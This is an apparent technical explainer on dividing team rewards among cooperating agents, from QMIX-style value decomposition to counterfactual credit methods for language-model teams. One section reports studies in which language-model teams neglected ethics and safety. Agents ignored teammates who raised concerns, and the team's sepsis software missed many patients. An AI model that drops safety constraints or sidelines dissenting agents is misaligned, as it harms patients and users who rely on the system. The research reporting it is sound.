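If its teammate chooses at random, an agent loses 5.3 on average by picking A and 4 by picking B or C, so VDN's agents avoid A. QMIX gives all five pairs that include A the same value, close to their average of −8, so the best pair, where both agents pick A, is valued the same as the worst ones. QTRAN's sum is far too high for the pairs where only one agent picks A, but it is still highest for the best pair, so the agents choose correctly. QTRAN's separate network for the joint value also learned all the true payoffs to within 0.02.

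The same pattern appeared in a hunting game, where the team earned a point if at least two predators caught a prey together and paid a penalty if one caught it alone. With a low penalty, all three methods learned to hunt, but VDN and QMIX learned more slowly than QTRAN. With four predators and a higher penalty, the VDN and QMIX agents learned to run away from the prey. QTRAN's basic version also failed at the highest penalty, but a variant with a stricter condition kept improving.

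### Weighted QMIX and QPLEX

Weighted QMIX keeps monotonic mixing but weights errors more heavily for some joint actions than for others. A second, unrestricted network estimates the joint value. In one version, a joint action gets full weight in the fit if it is the agents' current choice or if this network estimates a higher value for it than for that choice. All others get a smaller weight $\alpha$. The monotonic estimate can then be inaccurate for poor joint actions as long as it isn't too high.

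QPLEX removes the monotonic restriction. It splits each agent's values into the value of its favourite action, $V_i$, and a shortfall for each action, $A_i=Q_i-V_i$, which is zero for the favourite and negative for the rest. The joint value is

$$Q=\sum_i\big[V_i+\lambda_i A_i\big],$$

leaving out a further rescaling that depends on the state. The weights $\lambda_i$ are positive but can depend on everyone's actions. Whatever they are, the total is highest when every shortfall is zero, which is exactly what IGM requires.

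For the search agents, let agent 1 favour A and agent 2 favour B, with $V_1+V_2=16$ and a shortfall of −1 for each agent's other source. If only agent 2 switches to its other source, a weight of 6 gives the correct value of 10. If only agent 1 switches, a weight of 10 gives the correct value of 6. If both switch, weights near zero bring the value close to 16. QPLEX can therefore approximate, to any desired accuracy, a team reward that neither VDN nor QMIX can represent.

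In principle, QPLEX can represent every joint value that satisfies IGM. Amato points out that common implementations compute the weights from the state without the agents' histories, so they lose this generality when agents see only part of the environment.

### QMIX in StarCraft

Despite its restriction, QMIX became the standard value-based method for cooperative teams. In 2018, Rashid and colleagues compared it with VDN and with independent Q-learners on six battles in StarCraft II, running each method 20 times. The independent learners never learned to win consistently. VDN matched QMIX in a battle between eight identical marines on each side, where the simple rule of attacking the nearest enemy already worked very well. QMIX's lead was largest in the two biggest battles between mixed armies, where VDN did worse than that rule.

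With mixed armies, QMIX's agents learned to block the enemy's close-combat units with their own while their long-range units fired from a safe distance. Tests with parts of QMIX removed showed that it needed both the full state and the nonlinear mixing in these battles. Without the state, it did about as well as VDN or slightly better.

In their 2020 follow-up, Rashid and colleagues turned such battles into a public benchmark, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge. QMIX again outperformed the other methods, which now included COMA. QTRAN did poorly despite its more general condition. Meeting that condition exactly would take too much computation, so QTRAN only penalises violations, and Rashid and colleagues found these penalties hard to optimise in complex tasks.

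Tao and colleagues suggest that StarCraft suits monotonic methods because one unit's action in a single step has little effect on the overall result. If so, QMIX's success there is weak evidence of how it would do on tasks where a single uncoordinated choice greatly lowers the team's reward.

### Why more general methods still get stuck

A method that can represent the right values doesn't necessarily learn them. Tao and colleagues studied this by treating training as a series of fits. The actions the agents currently value most affect the next fit, through the data or the weights, and that fit may change which actions they value most. Tao and colleagues call a joint action a stable point if it still has the highest value after the values are refitted around it. A method can reliably find the best joint action only if that action is stable in every such fit and no other joint action is.

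Weighted QMIX sometimes fails because the best joint action isn't stable, however small $\alpha$ is. This happens with the two search agents. Suppose agent 1 favours A, agent 2 favours B, and the learner samples all four action pairs equally often. A fit that keeps these preferences has a weighted error of about $50.7\alpha$. The error is below $36\alpha$ if both agents favour A, so the next fit switches agent 2 to A.

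Once QPLEX's training reaches the best joint action, it stays there, but it can also stay at some worse ones, so the outcome depends on where training starts. ResQ, another method designed to overcome QMIX's restriction, has no stable point except the best joint action, but its training can still drift away from it.

Tao and colleagues propose to find a good joint action in several rounds. Their example is a game with these payoffs:

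| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: A | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| Agent 1: B | −12 | 3 | 0 |
| Agent 1: C | −12 | 0 | 5 |

The best monotonic fit assigns −8 to every pair that includes A, so the agents both choose C and get 5. In the second round, the learner subtracts 5 from every payoff and replaces negative results with zero. Only the best pair still has a positive value, 3, and a monotonic fit can find it. A third round brings no improvement, so the agents stop and use the second round's choice.

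They prove that a joint action with the lowest target value can't be stable if exploration is rare enough and the fit is ideal. This rules out staying at an action no better than the last one, but it doesn't ensure that the fits settle. The second round could still move both search agents back and forth between A and B, as in the cycle described above.

In experiments, the multi-round method did best when miscoordination greatly reduced the reward. In games with three agents and five actions each, it always found the best outcome, while QMIX got close to the smallest positive reward. With five agents and eight actions, the multi-round method often failed because random exploration rarely found a positive reward, but it still beat the other methods. In a hunting game with eight agents, every method did well when there was no penalty for a lone capture. At a penalty of 5, the others mostly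 avoided capturing anything, while the multi-round method still performed well. On StarCraft, the multi-round method was best or tied for best on six maps, compared with three for QMIX and one each for QPLEX, QTRAN and weighted QMIX. But Amato ranks QPLEX among the best-performing methods that train agents centrally and have them act separately, so the ranking probably depends on the tasks.

The drawback is that the agents no longer act alone. In each round, every agent needs to know what all the others chose in the previous one, and a joint value network has to estimate whether the new choice is better. Tao and colleagues note that the method amounts to several rounds of communication. This is a serious problem for robots without a radio link, but probably a small one for language-model agents that already exchange messages.

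### Decomposition in teams of language models

QMIX requires a fixed list of actions, but a language model can write an almost unlimited number of replies. One workaround is to sort the replies into groups, as Deshmukh and colleagues do in COSAC. COSAC uses an additive split to assign credit rather than to choose actions. It collects a batch of runs from a team that acts in a fixed order, then uses linear regression to fit the team reward as a sum of one term per agent.

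COSAC credits an agent by having it and the agents after it generate new replies from the same point, then using the fitted sum to predict the team reward. The agent's credit is the predicted reward after its actual reply minus the average prediction over the replies it might have given. This credit includes the agent's effect on later agents and requires no further scoring of the team's real result.

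The credit is exact if the fitted sum is exact. Otherwise, the error depends on how much the misfit changes with the agent's action and how strongly that action influences later agents. Deshmukh and colleagues tested a case that no sum can represent. Two agents each pick one of four numbers, the second after seeing the first's choice. The team gets 1 if both numbers are odd or both are even, and −1 otherwise. The measure of lost reward over training was 0.144 with the additive fit and 0.104 when both agents received the team reward, so the bad decomposition was worse than none. Adding a term for every pair of actions reduced the loss to 0.084, but the number of such terms grows quickly as agents and groups of replies are added.

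They then trained four small language models to answer science questions one after another, grouping replies by the answer chosen. When the team reward depended on all four agreeing on the right answer, COSAC averaged 0.72 over training, and a method that gives every agent the same credit averaged 0.66. When the reward counted individual correct answers, COSAC averaged 0.76 and the shared-credit method 0.74, though the shared-credit method finished slightly ahead. COSAC's smaller advantage here is surprising, since individual correctness fits an additive model much better than consensus does. The experiment used only ten questions, so the difference may be due to chance.

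In a second experiment, a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finaliser wrote short programs, and the team reward was the share of tests that the final program passed. COSAC grouped the replies by textual similarity and included terms for pairs of agents. Its reward averaged 0.948 over training, compared with 0.867 for shared credit. But one of the ten tasks accounted for 81% of the gain. Without that task, COSAC still reduced the lost reward by 24%. Across all ten tasks, it did better on four, tied on two and did worse on four. Both methods reached the same final reward in 22 of 30 paired runs, so the results are at best evidence of somewhat faster learning.

 

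*Agent Q-Mix* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies QMIX itself to learn how language-model agents should communicate, leaving the language models unchanged. In each round, a small network for each of three agents picks one of six actions, such as working alone, sending its message to everyone, collecting everyone's answers or debating with one partner. The team reward is a weighted accuracy score minus a weighted penalty for the tokens used. Training used only 15 examples each for coding, reasoning and mathematics.

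Monotonic mixing assumes that the ranking of an agent's six actions doesn't depend on what its teammates pick in the same round. This is doubtful here because, for example, collecting both teammates' answers adds no new connection if they are already sending their messages to everyone. The agents can adapt in the next round, because their networks' outputs depend on the earlier communication.

With the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, Agent Q-Mix averaged 72.7% on seven benchmarks, compared with 68.6% for AutoGen, the best of the other multi-agent systems, and 48.7% for a single model. On 250 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, Agent Q-Mix with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 20.8%, four questions more than the next-best systems, which scored 19.2%. When Jiang and colleagues replaced one of the three agents with one that deliberately gave wrong answers, the team got two fewer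 questions right on a 70-question reasoning test, compared with seven fewer for AutoGen. The main comparisons are with other ways of organising communication, not other ways of splitting the value, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from monotonic mixing.

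## Why can a team with fully factored rewards still end up with a bad result?

Factoredness only concerns changes by one agent at a time, and it takes the team reward $G$ as given. A team with fully factored rewards can therefore still do badly when a better result requires several agents to change together, or when $G$ leaves out something the designer cares about.

### Stuck where no single change helps

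Suppose two coding agents each write half of a program and can use either an old or a new data format. The halves work together only if the formats match, and the new format makes the program faster. The table gives the team reward.

| | Agent 2: old format | Agent 2: new format |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: old format | 6 | 0 |
| Agent 1: new format | 0 | 10 |

If both agents use the old format and one switches alone, the team reward falls from 6 to 0. A factored reward must fall too, so neither agent gains by switching alone. Both agents using the old format is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and so is both using the new one.

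With factored rewards, the best joint choice is always an equilibrium, because no change can raise $G$ above its maximum. The per-fact reward lacks this property because it draws both search agents to source A.

In *Potential Games* (1996), the game theorists Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley describe a wider class of games with this structure. A game has an ordinal potential if some function $P$ of the joint choice rises exactly when a player who changes its action alone gains from the change:

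$$u_i(a_i,a_{-i})>u_i(a'_i,a_{-i})\iff P(a_i,a_{-i})>P(a'_i,a_{-i}),$$

where $u_i$ is player $i$'s reward. Swapping $a_i$ and $a'_i$ shows that ties must match as well. For a single joint decision, then, local rewards are factored exactly when $G$ is an ordinal potential of the game they create. If the agents take turns and each makes only changes that raise its own reward, $G$ rises at every step. They can never return to an earlier joint choice, so with finitely many choices they must stop at an equilibrium. But they stop at the first one they reach, which may be the old format.

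The team can miss out on an arbitrarily large reward this way. If the new format were worth 1,000 instead of 10, both agents using the old one would still be an equilibrium.

Whether agents get stuck on the old format depends on where they start. If agent 2 uses the new format with probability $p$, the team's average reward is $10p$ when agent 1 uses the new format and $6(1-p)$ when it uses the old one. The new format is better only if $p$ is above 3/8, so agents that start by choosing at random tend to find the better equilibrium. But language models start with habits from earlier training. If each agent starts out using the old format 80% of the time, the old format earns 4.8 on average and the new one 2, so both agents learn to use the old format even more.

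One remedy is to test changes by several agents at once. With ten agents and ten actions each, there are 90 ways for one agent to change and 3,645 ways for two to change together. Testing pairs is often practical, but the number of combinations grows quickly as more agents change together. If an orchestrator suspects that a better joint choice exists, it can instruct both agents to use the new format without this search.

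### When nothing counts until enough agents are in place

In a tightly coupled task, agents get no credit until enough of them act together. Researchers at Oregon State University study such tasks with simulated rovers. A point of interest counts only if a certain number of rovers observe it at the same time.

Suppose a point is worth 10 to the team, but only if three rovers are there at once. The first rover to arrive earns a difference reward of 0, the same as for driving anywhere else. This reward is factored, because the rover's arrival didn't change the team's result, but it gives the rover nothing to learn from. Random exploration seldom brings three rovers to the point at once, and it would bring six there even less often.

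Rahmattalabi, Chung and Tumer (2016), in *D++*, proposed a reward that imagines the missing partners. It adds $n$ copies of agent $i$ to the actual state and divides the resulting gain by $n$:

$$D^{\,n}_{++}(i)=\frac{G(z\text{ with }n\text{ copies of agent }i\text{ added})-G(z)}{n}.$$

The learner uses the ordinary difference reward if it is at least as large as the reward calculated with the maximum number of copies. Otherwise, it adds copies one at a time until the reward rises. If distance did not affect the score, a rover at the point would earn the following rewards.

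| Rovers at the point | Team reward | Difference reward | Reward under D++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 (two copies needed) |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 (one copy needed) |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 (no copies needed) |

The first rover now has a reason to go to the point and wait. In tests with 12 robots and 10 points, each needing three or six observers, Rahmattalabi and colleagues found that D++ outperformed both the team reward and the difference reward.

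D++ achieves this by giving up factoredness. Suppose the team has only three rovers, all at a second point that is worth 4 and also needs three rovers. Each has a difference reward of 4. If one leaves for the point worth 10, the team's result falls from 4 to 0, but D++ raises that rover's own reward to 5. This helps because staying at the poorer point is an equilibrium, and one rover has to leave first. The second rover to move then earns 10, and the third completes the observation.

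Zerbel and Tumer tested almost exactly this situation in *The Power of Suggestion*. They ran each test 30 times with three rovers, which had time to visit only one of the two points, worth 10 and 4. Teams trained on the team reward or the difference reward failed to coordinate consistently. Teams trained on D++ did better, and whenever they coordinated, they chose the point worth 10. When the task required six rovers at a point and the team had only six, the team reward and the difference reward failed in every run, and D++ was very unreliable.

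D++ can also encourage an agent to wait for partners who are unlikely to come. Zerbel and Tumer give the example of a rover waiting at a point that needs five more rovers when another point needs only two more. They added a supervisor that chooses the imagined partners. At points it prioritizes, the supervisor supplies partners who can complete the observation. Elsewhere it supplies partners who do nothing, so the rover gets no reward for waiting.

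With three rovers, the team learned to go to the point worth 10 in all 30 runs when the supervisor preferred that point. When the supervisor preferred the point worth 4, the team went there in 83% of runs, so the supervisor's preference can override the team reward. With six rovers, even the teams steered toward the point worth 4 had a slightly higher average score than those using D++ alone. The D++ teams must therefore have averaged less than 4 out of a possible 10.

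Copies also help little if the task needs partners with different abilities. In *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems*, Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer had 18 rovers of three types observe 10 points, which needed particular combinations of types. D++ with copies failed to learn coordination. Dixit and colleagues let each agent track which types of imagined partner had produced a reward and choose those more often. This did over 40% better than picking the types at random.

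Another approach keeps the team reward unchanged and helps the agents find the rare joint actions that earn it. Exploration methods often give an agent a bonus for observations unlike its earlier ones, but several agents can each explore widely without meeting at the right place. In *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration*, Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer (2026) base the bonus on what the whole team observes. Their method estimates how likely an agent's new observation is, given what its teammates currently see, and compares this with the likelihood of the agent's previous observation, as if the agent had stood still.

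Aydeniz and colleagues tested teams of three to six rovers on a map with a single distant point that needed every rover. Agents with the ordinary novelty bonus failed to observe it, while agents with the team-based bonus learned to score highly. The result is strong, but the reason for it is less clear. They say they want to favor observations that fit the teammates' observations, but their published algorithm reverses the sign of the comparison before calculating the bonus, so an agent gets a larger bonus for an observation with fewer close matches in its own history. They also multiplied the bonus by the point's value whenever a rover came within range of it, a hint that many real tasks wouldn't provide. They didn't compare the bonus with D++.

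In *Curriculum Learning for Tightly Coupled Multiagent Systems*, Rockefeller, Mannion and Tumer instead start with easier tasks and gradually increase the map size and the number of agents that each subtask needs. They found that this makes it easier to learn from rare rewards.

### When both agents correct the same mistake

Two search agents at the same source can each make a move that would help if only one of them made it but hurts when both do. If they keep updating at the same time, they can repeat the mistake indefinitely. The table shows this for agents that start at source A and learn from their difference rewards.

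| Update | Both agents change at once | Agents take turns |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A and A, 10 facts | A and A, 10 facts |
| 1 | B and B, 6 facts | B and A, 16 facts |
| 2 | A and A, 10 facts | B and A, 16 facts |
| 3 | B and B, 6 facts | B and A, 16 facts |

Wolpert and Tumer mention a similar problem in economics, the liquidity trap, in which a behavior helps the whole system when some people adopt it but is harmful when everyone does.

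Taking turns works because the other agents stay fixed while one agent changes, as the definition of factoredness assumes. Amato lists these sequential updates as an established training method. They are slow, however, because a team of a hundred agents needs a hundred updates before every agent has changed once.

Smaller steps also help. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 read A. The expected team reward is

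$$6+10p_1+10p_2-16p_1p_2.$$

When each agent slightly adjusts its probability in the direction that raises its expected difference reward, the two adjustments together follow the upward slope of this one function, so the team reward rises on average if the steps are small enough. The agents in the table overshoot because each one switches completely. Such overshooting may be one reason independent PPO did so poorly in StarCraft without its limit on policy changes.

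But small steps can't make two identical agents behave differently. If both always have the same probability $p$ of reading A, the expected reward is $6+20p-16p^2$. This is highest at $p=5/8$, where the team finds 12.25 facts on average instead of 16. Independent learners will usually move away from this point, because any small difference between them grows. If agent 2 becomes slightly more likely to read A, agent 1 gains by reading B more often. Two copies of one language model that share their weights and receive the same prompt never develop such a difference, however long they train. The designer can fix this by giving them different roles in the prompt or letting the orchestrator assign the sources.

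### What the team reward leaves out

Suppose the search team's reward counts relevant facts but ignores whether the sources are reliable. An agent that skips the reliability check has time to extract one more fact, which raises $G$ from 16 to 17. Any factored reward for that agent rises too, so training discourages the check, and does so faster when the reward is easier to learn from. Wolpert and Tumer's theory takes the team reward as given, so it doesn't protect against a bad one.

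Two studies found that a team of language models can neglect a goal that a single agent would respect. Both studies prompted the agents rather than training them on local rewards, so they are direct evidence of how a goal gets lost when a task is divided, but only indirect evidence about reward design.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams on 12 tasks. In ten of them, the agents wrote consulting proposals for situations in which US federal agencies had taken action against real companies. One such proposal was for increasing a bank's profits without discriminatory lending. In the other two tasks, the agents wrote software, one program to recommend news articles and one to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

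With Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. A language model graded the proposals' ethics from 1 to 7, using principles from the constitution Anthropic publishes for its models. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher, partly because they refused more often, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals. Human raters, who didn't know which proposals came from teams, also found the teams' proposals less ethical, scoring them 0.38 on average, compared with 0.72 for single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

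The transcripts suggest how this happened. Managers divided the work into subtasks, and agents tended to drop constraints that the managers hadn't written into them. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did them without considering ethics. When other agents raised concerns, teammates often ignored those agents and stopped emailing them.

The gap varies by model and task. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap, on a 0-to-1 scale, shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 for consulting and from 0.15 to 0.01 for sepsis, but stayed at 0.14 for news. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with two OpenAI GPT models.

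In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause and tested possible fixes. In their main experiments, a manager divided the sepsis and news tasks among eight coders, who couldn't message each other. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Anthropic models.

The sepsis software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than \$1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost \$4,000 and discharging one cost \$500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to catch at least 27 of them. Treating only those 27 and discharging everyone else would still cost an average of \$1,445 per patient. The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to choose which one to give up.

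With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In the news task, where safety meant recommending less misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A designer therefore can't predict a team's behavior from how capable its model is or from its results on another task.

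Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else to solve. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete software, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. On average across the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than teams did. Adjusting for those three behaviors reduced the difference to 4 points. In the news task, the three behaviors accounted for much less of the gap.

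The most reliable fix was for the manager to write a safety document for the whole system and make one coder responsible for the system's safety, with authority to edit any file. This brought the sepsis teams back to the level of single agents, but with Opus 4.6 the news team was still 8 points behind. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.

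In the sepsis task, the manager knew the safety goal, but the team still neglected it. If such a manager also graded each coder on its assigned module, the grades could easily leave out safety too. With a team reward that includes safety, a difference reward would be lower for any coder whose change caused the software to miss more patients.

The designer still has to decide how much safety counts in $G$. Srinivasan and colleagues' cost score runs from 0 if the software treats everyone to 1 if it treats no one, and their safety score is the share of sepsis cases caught. If $G$ were the cost score alone, the highest-scoring software would discharge all 100 patients, and with factored rewards every coder would be rewarded for moving the software towards that result.

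Now suppose $G$ is the sum of the two scores. Treating one more patient lowers the cost score by 0.01, and catching one more of the 28 cases raises the safety score by about 0.036. So treating a patient raises $G$ on average when their chance of sepsis is above 28%. If safety counts ten times as much, the threshold falls to 2.8%. Factored rewards would train the coders towards either threshold equally well, so the designer has to decide how much a missed case counts before dividing the credit.

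## Can the counterfactual be run directly in a team of language-model agents?

A program can often return a team of language-model agents to an earlier moment and run the counterfactual directly. If the agents communicate only through text, the program can copy the text up to that moment, insert a different message and let the rest of the team continue to a final result. COMA has to predict what would have followed a different action, because a program can't return a StarCraft battle to an earlier moment.

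COMA averages over every action an agent could have taken. This step is also harder with language-model agents, because each action is a whole message and there are too many possible messages to list. A learner can only sample some of them.

Chen and colleagues' C3 (credit assignment by counterfactual continuation) is a method based on sampling and rerunning. Of the 84 papers and systems in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, C3 is the only one that explicitly estimates the counterfactual credit of individual messages.

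### Trying a different message

C3 treats a run as a series of decision points. At each one, one agent reads its context and writes one message. The program first records an ordinary run. At a decision point, it takes the recorded text up to that moment, called the prefix, and has the agent write $n$ alternative messages from it. For each alternative, the program resets the team to the prefix, inserts the message and lets the later agents finish the task, which produces one continuation. Because the later agents choose their words partly at random, the program runs $c$ continuations per alternative and averages the final rewards.

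Write $R_{j,m}$ for the final reward of continuation $m$ of message $j$. The message's estimated value and its credit are

$$\hat Q_j=\frac1c\sum_{m=1}^{c}R_{j,m},\qquad \hat A_j=\hat Q_j-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k\ne j}\hat Q_k.$$

The baseline is the average value of the other alternatives. It excludes the message's own value so that a good message doesn't raise its own baseline.

Suppose search agent 1 has read source A and writes a note to agent 2, which then chooses a source. The program tries four notes with four continuations each.

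| Agent 1's note | Agent 2 then reads | Average team reward | Average for the other notes | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I have covered A, so please read B." | B, B, B, B | 16 | 12 | +4 |
| "I found ten facts." | A, B, A, B | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| "Here are my facts." | B, A, A, B | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| "Source A is excellent." | A, A, A, A | 10 | 14 | −4 |

Only the prefix stays fixed, so Agent 2 responds to each note and the credit includes the effect of its response. When agents act one at a time, C3 estimates the same quantity as COMA's advantage, but it uses real continuations instead of a critic's predictions.

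Chen and colleagues prove that the credit is correct on average. With enough continuations, it ranks an agent's messages in the same order as the expected team reward, so it is factored in that sense. A worse message can still rank above a better one by chance when there are only a few continuations.

### Does the record hold everything that matters?

The proof assumes that resetting the text really resets the team. Write $\tau_{<u}$ for the recorded prefix at decision point $u$, and $S_u$ for the complete state, which includes everything that can affect what happens next. For every message $a$ that the learner wants to try, the condition is

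$$P(\text{later messages},R\mid \text{insert }a,\ \tau_{<u})=P(\text{later messages},R\mid \text{insert }a,\ S_u).$$

In other words, knowing the complete state would not help anyone predict the rest of the run better than they could from the record alone. This holds automatically in the teams that Chen and colleagues tested, because each agent's prompt consists of the task, earlier messages and a fixed template.

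In other systems, the condition holds if the program records every relevant tool result, memory entry and decision about who acts next, and restores them all on reset. Chen and colleagues call this the recorded case. In the resampled case, the program redraws something random, such as a simulated customer's reply, from the same distribution. The credit is still correct on average, but noisier. C3 offers no guarantee in the hidden-state case, where something that matters is neither recorded nor redrawn from the same distribution. For example, a coding agent may have deleted a file that the restored text still describes.

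Besides adding noise, hidden state can make even the sign of an action's credit impossible to determine from the record, as Zhang proves in the survey of credit assignment mentioned earlier. Suppose a server can be in one of two states, which the log doesn't show. The agent always restarts the server in the first state and waits in the second, and every run succeeds. Restarting might work in both states and waiting only in the second, which would make restarting better on average. But it's also possible that waiting works in both and restarting only in the first, which would make waiting better. The logs would be identical in either case, so collecting more of them wouldn't show which action is better.

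Feeding a model its earlier text also doesn't restore its internal state exactly, and small numerical differences can change what it writes next. Zhang recommends repeating supposedly identical branches to measure this noise.

### How accurate is the credit?

Chen and colleagues compared C3 with a critic on a two-agent team that solves mathematics problems. One agent, the Reasoner, writes a plan, and the other, the Actor, writes the solution. Both used the small model Qwen3-4B with its weights fixed. At each of 100 decision points that the critic hadn't seen, the researchers ranked four alternative plans by running 16 fresh continuations of each, and used this ranking as the reference.

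With four continuations per plan, C3's rankings had an average correlation of 0.69 with the reference, compared with 0.29 for the critic. A second set of 16 continuations had a correlation of 0.73 with the first, so C3 was already close to the best agreement one could expect. The critic had learned from the same kind of continuations at 400 other decision points, and training it on two or four times as much data didn't close the gap. But the critic was a small text model, and a larger one might do better. A trained critic can also score a message without any continuations.

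The noise in C3's credit follows a simple formula. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the final reward after a given message, and $B_u=nc$ the number of continuations at the decision point. For a given set of alternatives, the variance of each credit is

$$\frac{\sigma^2n^2}{B_u(n-1)}.$$

The number of agents doesn't appear in the formula for the noise. Fixing the prefix removes the noise from earlier agents, and later agents matter only through $\sigma^2$, which can't exceed 1/4 if the team either passes or fails. Across six team designs, the measured noise was between 0.90 and 1.07 times the predicted value. The noise can still be large. With four alternatives, four continuations each and an even chance of success, the standard deviation of a credit is 0.29 on a scale where success is worth 1.

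Adding agents can also make credit harder to assign by reducing how much any one message matters. The table shows results for the first decision point in each team, again with four alternatives and four continuations. To measure reliability, Chen and colleagues split the continuations in half and correlated the rankings from each half.

| Team | Messages per run | Variance of the messages' true values | Noise variance of a message's average | Reliability |
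|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 2 | 0.077 | 0.023 | 0.64 |
| Three agents | 3 | 0.014 | 0.038 | 0.16 |
| Two agents, alternating twice | 4 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.46 |
| Planner, two parallel solvers, integrator | 4 | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.28 |
| Five agents | 5 | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.15 |
| Ten agents | 10 | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.01 |

In the ten-agent team, the first agent only restates the problem, so its alternative messages hardly differ in value. The variance of the noise is about twice that in the two-agent team, and the variance of the differences the learner is trying to detect is about 25 times smaller. By these figures, matching the two-agent team's signal-to-noise ratio would take roughly 200 continuations per message instead of four.

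### Does better credit train a better team?

Chen and colleagues trained the two-agent team with C3 and with two alternatives, multi-agent PPO and MAGRPO. Multi-agent PPO uses a critic. MAGRPO is a team version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which runs a model several times on the same question and compares each run's reward with the group's average. MAGRPO gives every message in a run the same credit.

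C3 averaged 82.8% on MATH500 over five training runs, compared with 74.5% for MAGRPO and 69.3% for multi-agent PPO. Each message was limited to 512 tokens (words or parts of words). C3's lead over MAGRPO was 8.28 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.48 to 9.08. C3 had no statistically significant lead over MAGRPO on the other three benchmarks. On two of these, the untrained model was already close to the maximum, and the third had only 30 problems.

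The size of C3's lead on MATH500 may depend on the length limit. When Chen and colleagues raised the limit to 2,048 tokens, the untrained team scored 88.5%, C3 89.5%, and multi-agent PPO 88.9%. MAGRPO reached 89.0% before its training broke down and its score fell to 1.9%, so C3 was only half a point ahead of MAGRPO's best reported result. Some of the 8-point lead may have come from learning to finish within 512 tokens, which is a real improvement but a narrower one than better mathematical reasoning.

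### Removing an agent instead of replacing its message

A designer can also rerun the task without the agent. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* does this with a method called CCPO. A Thinker writes some reasoning, and a Solver reads it and answers. The Thinker's credit is the team's score minus the score when the Solver answers alone, which is the difference reward from earlier. Without the Solver there would be no answer to score, so the Solver's credit is a mixture of the team's score and the score it gets when answering alone. The team's score has more weight in the mixture if the Thinker has been helpful so far.

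Subtracting the result the Solver gets alone leaves the Thinker's gradient correct on average if that result doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote. CCPO meets this condition because the Solver starts again from the question. Deleting the Thinker's message from a finished transcript but keeping the replies to it would not meet the condition, because those replies could still contain the Thinker's ideas.

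Removing an agent measures something different from replacing its note. In the search example, suppose agent 2 reads source A if agent 1 is absent, so the team finds 10 facts. The four notes then earn 6, 3, 3 and 0 under removal. They would earn 3, 0, 0 and −3 if compared with agent 1's average note, which leads to 13 facts. Each note earns 3 more under removal because agent 1 also gets credit for being in the team. The notes keep the same order, so agent 1 still learns which is best.

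Comparisons between agents are less reliable because each agent has its own offset, so an ordinary message from one can earn a higher reward than an excellent message from another. The offset also depends on how later agents react to a missing message, which they may never have encountered in training. Chen and colleagues prove that more runs can't remove this effect, because extra runs only give a more precise measurement of the same altered situation.

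To measure the offsets, they blanked out the first agent's message in a three-agent team on 150 questions. They looked most closely at the 52 questions where the choice of message strongly influenced the final answer and affected the estimated score. On those questions, the offset averaged 0.02, but its average absolute value was 0.20. For comparison, the true values of alternative messages in that team had a standard deviation of about 0.12. Some of the 0.20 is sampling error, but a designer who used removal credit to decide which agent to retrain or drop could easily be misled.

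CCPO did better than a shared reward in 20 of the 33 reported comparisons, worse in 10 and the same in 3. With GRPO, it improved MATH500 scores for all four models tested, by 1.0 to 2.2 points. But on AMC23, a set of competition problems, the team using Qwen2.5-7B scored 45.0% with CCPO and 57.5% with the shared reward. With another optimiser, a team using OLMo3-7B scored 84.4% on MATH500 with CCPO and 87.0% with the shared reward. The evidence for an advantage is weak because each result comes from a single training run and CCPO used more computation.

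Subtracting the Solver's solo score should help the Thinker little, because GRPO already subtracts the average result on the same question. The Solver's separate answer is a fresh sample, unrelated to the particular message the Thinker wrote, so subtracting its score can't help distinguish good messages from bad ones and only adds noise. If the team is right 78% of the time on a question and the Solver alone 75%, the variance of the Thinker's reward on that question rises from 0.17 to 0.36. Removal should be more useful for an agent in the middle of a chain, because the run without that agent keeps the earlier messages and so shows how good a position the agent started from.

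### Shapley values

Removal gives two agents no credit if either could have done the job without the other. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, shares the credit in such cases. It adds the agents to the team one at a time, records how much each raises the result, and averages over every possible order. If $v(S)$ is the result of a team $S$ drawn from $N$ agents, agent $i$ receives

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

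If both search agents read source A, whichever comes first adds ten facts and the other adds none, so each gets an average value of 5. The values always add up to the team's result minus the result with no agents.

In this example, the Shapley value is the same as splitting the credit for duplicate facts. That split stopped being factored when source A held fourteen facts instead of ten, so Shapley values are not always factored. They also take a lot of computation, since ten agents can form 1,024 different teams.

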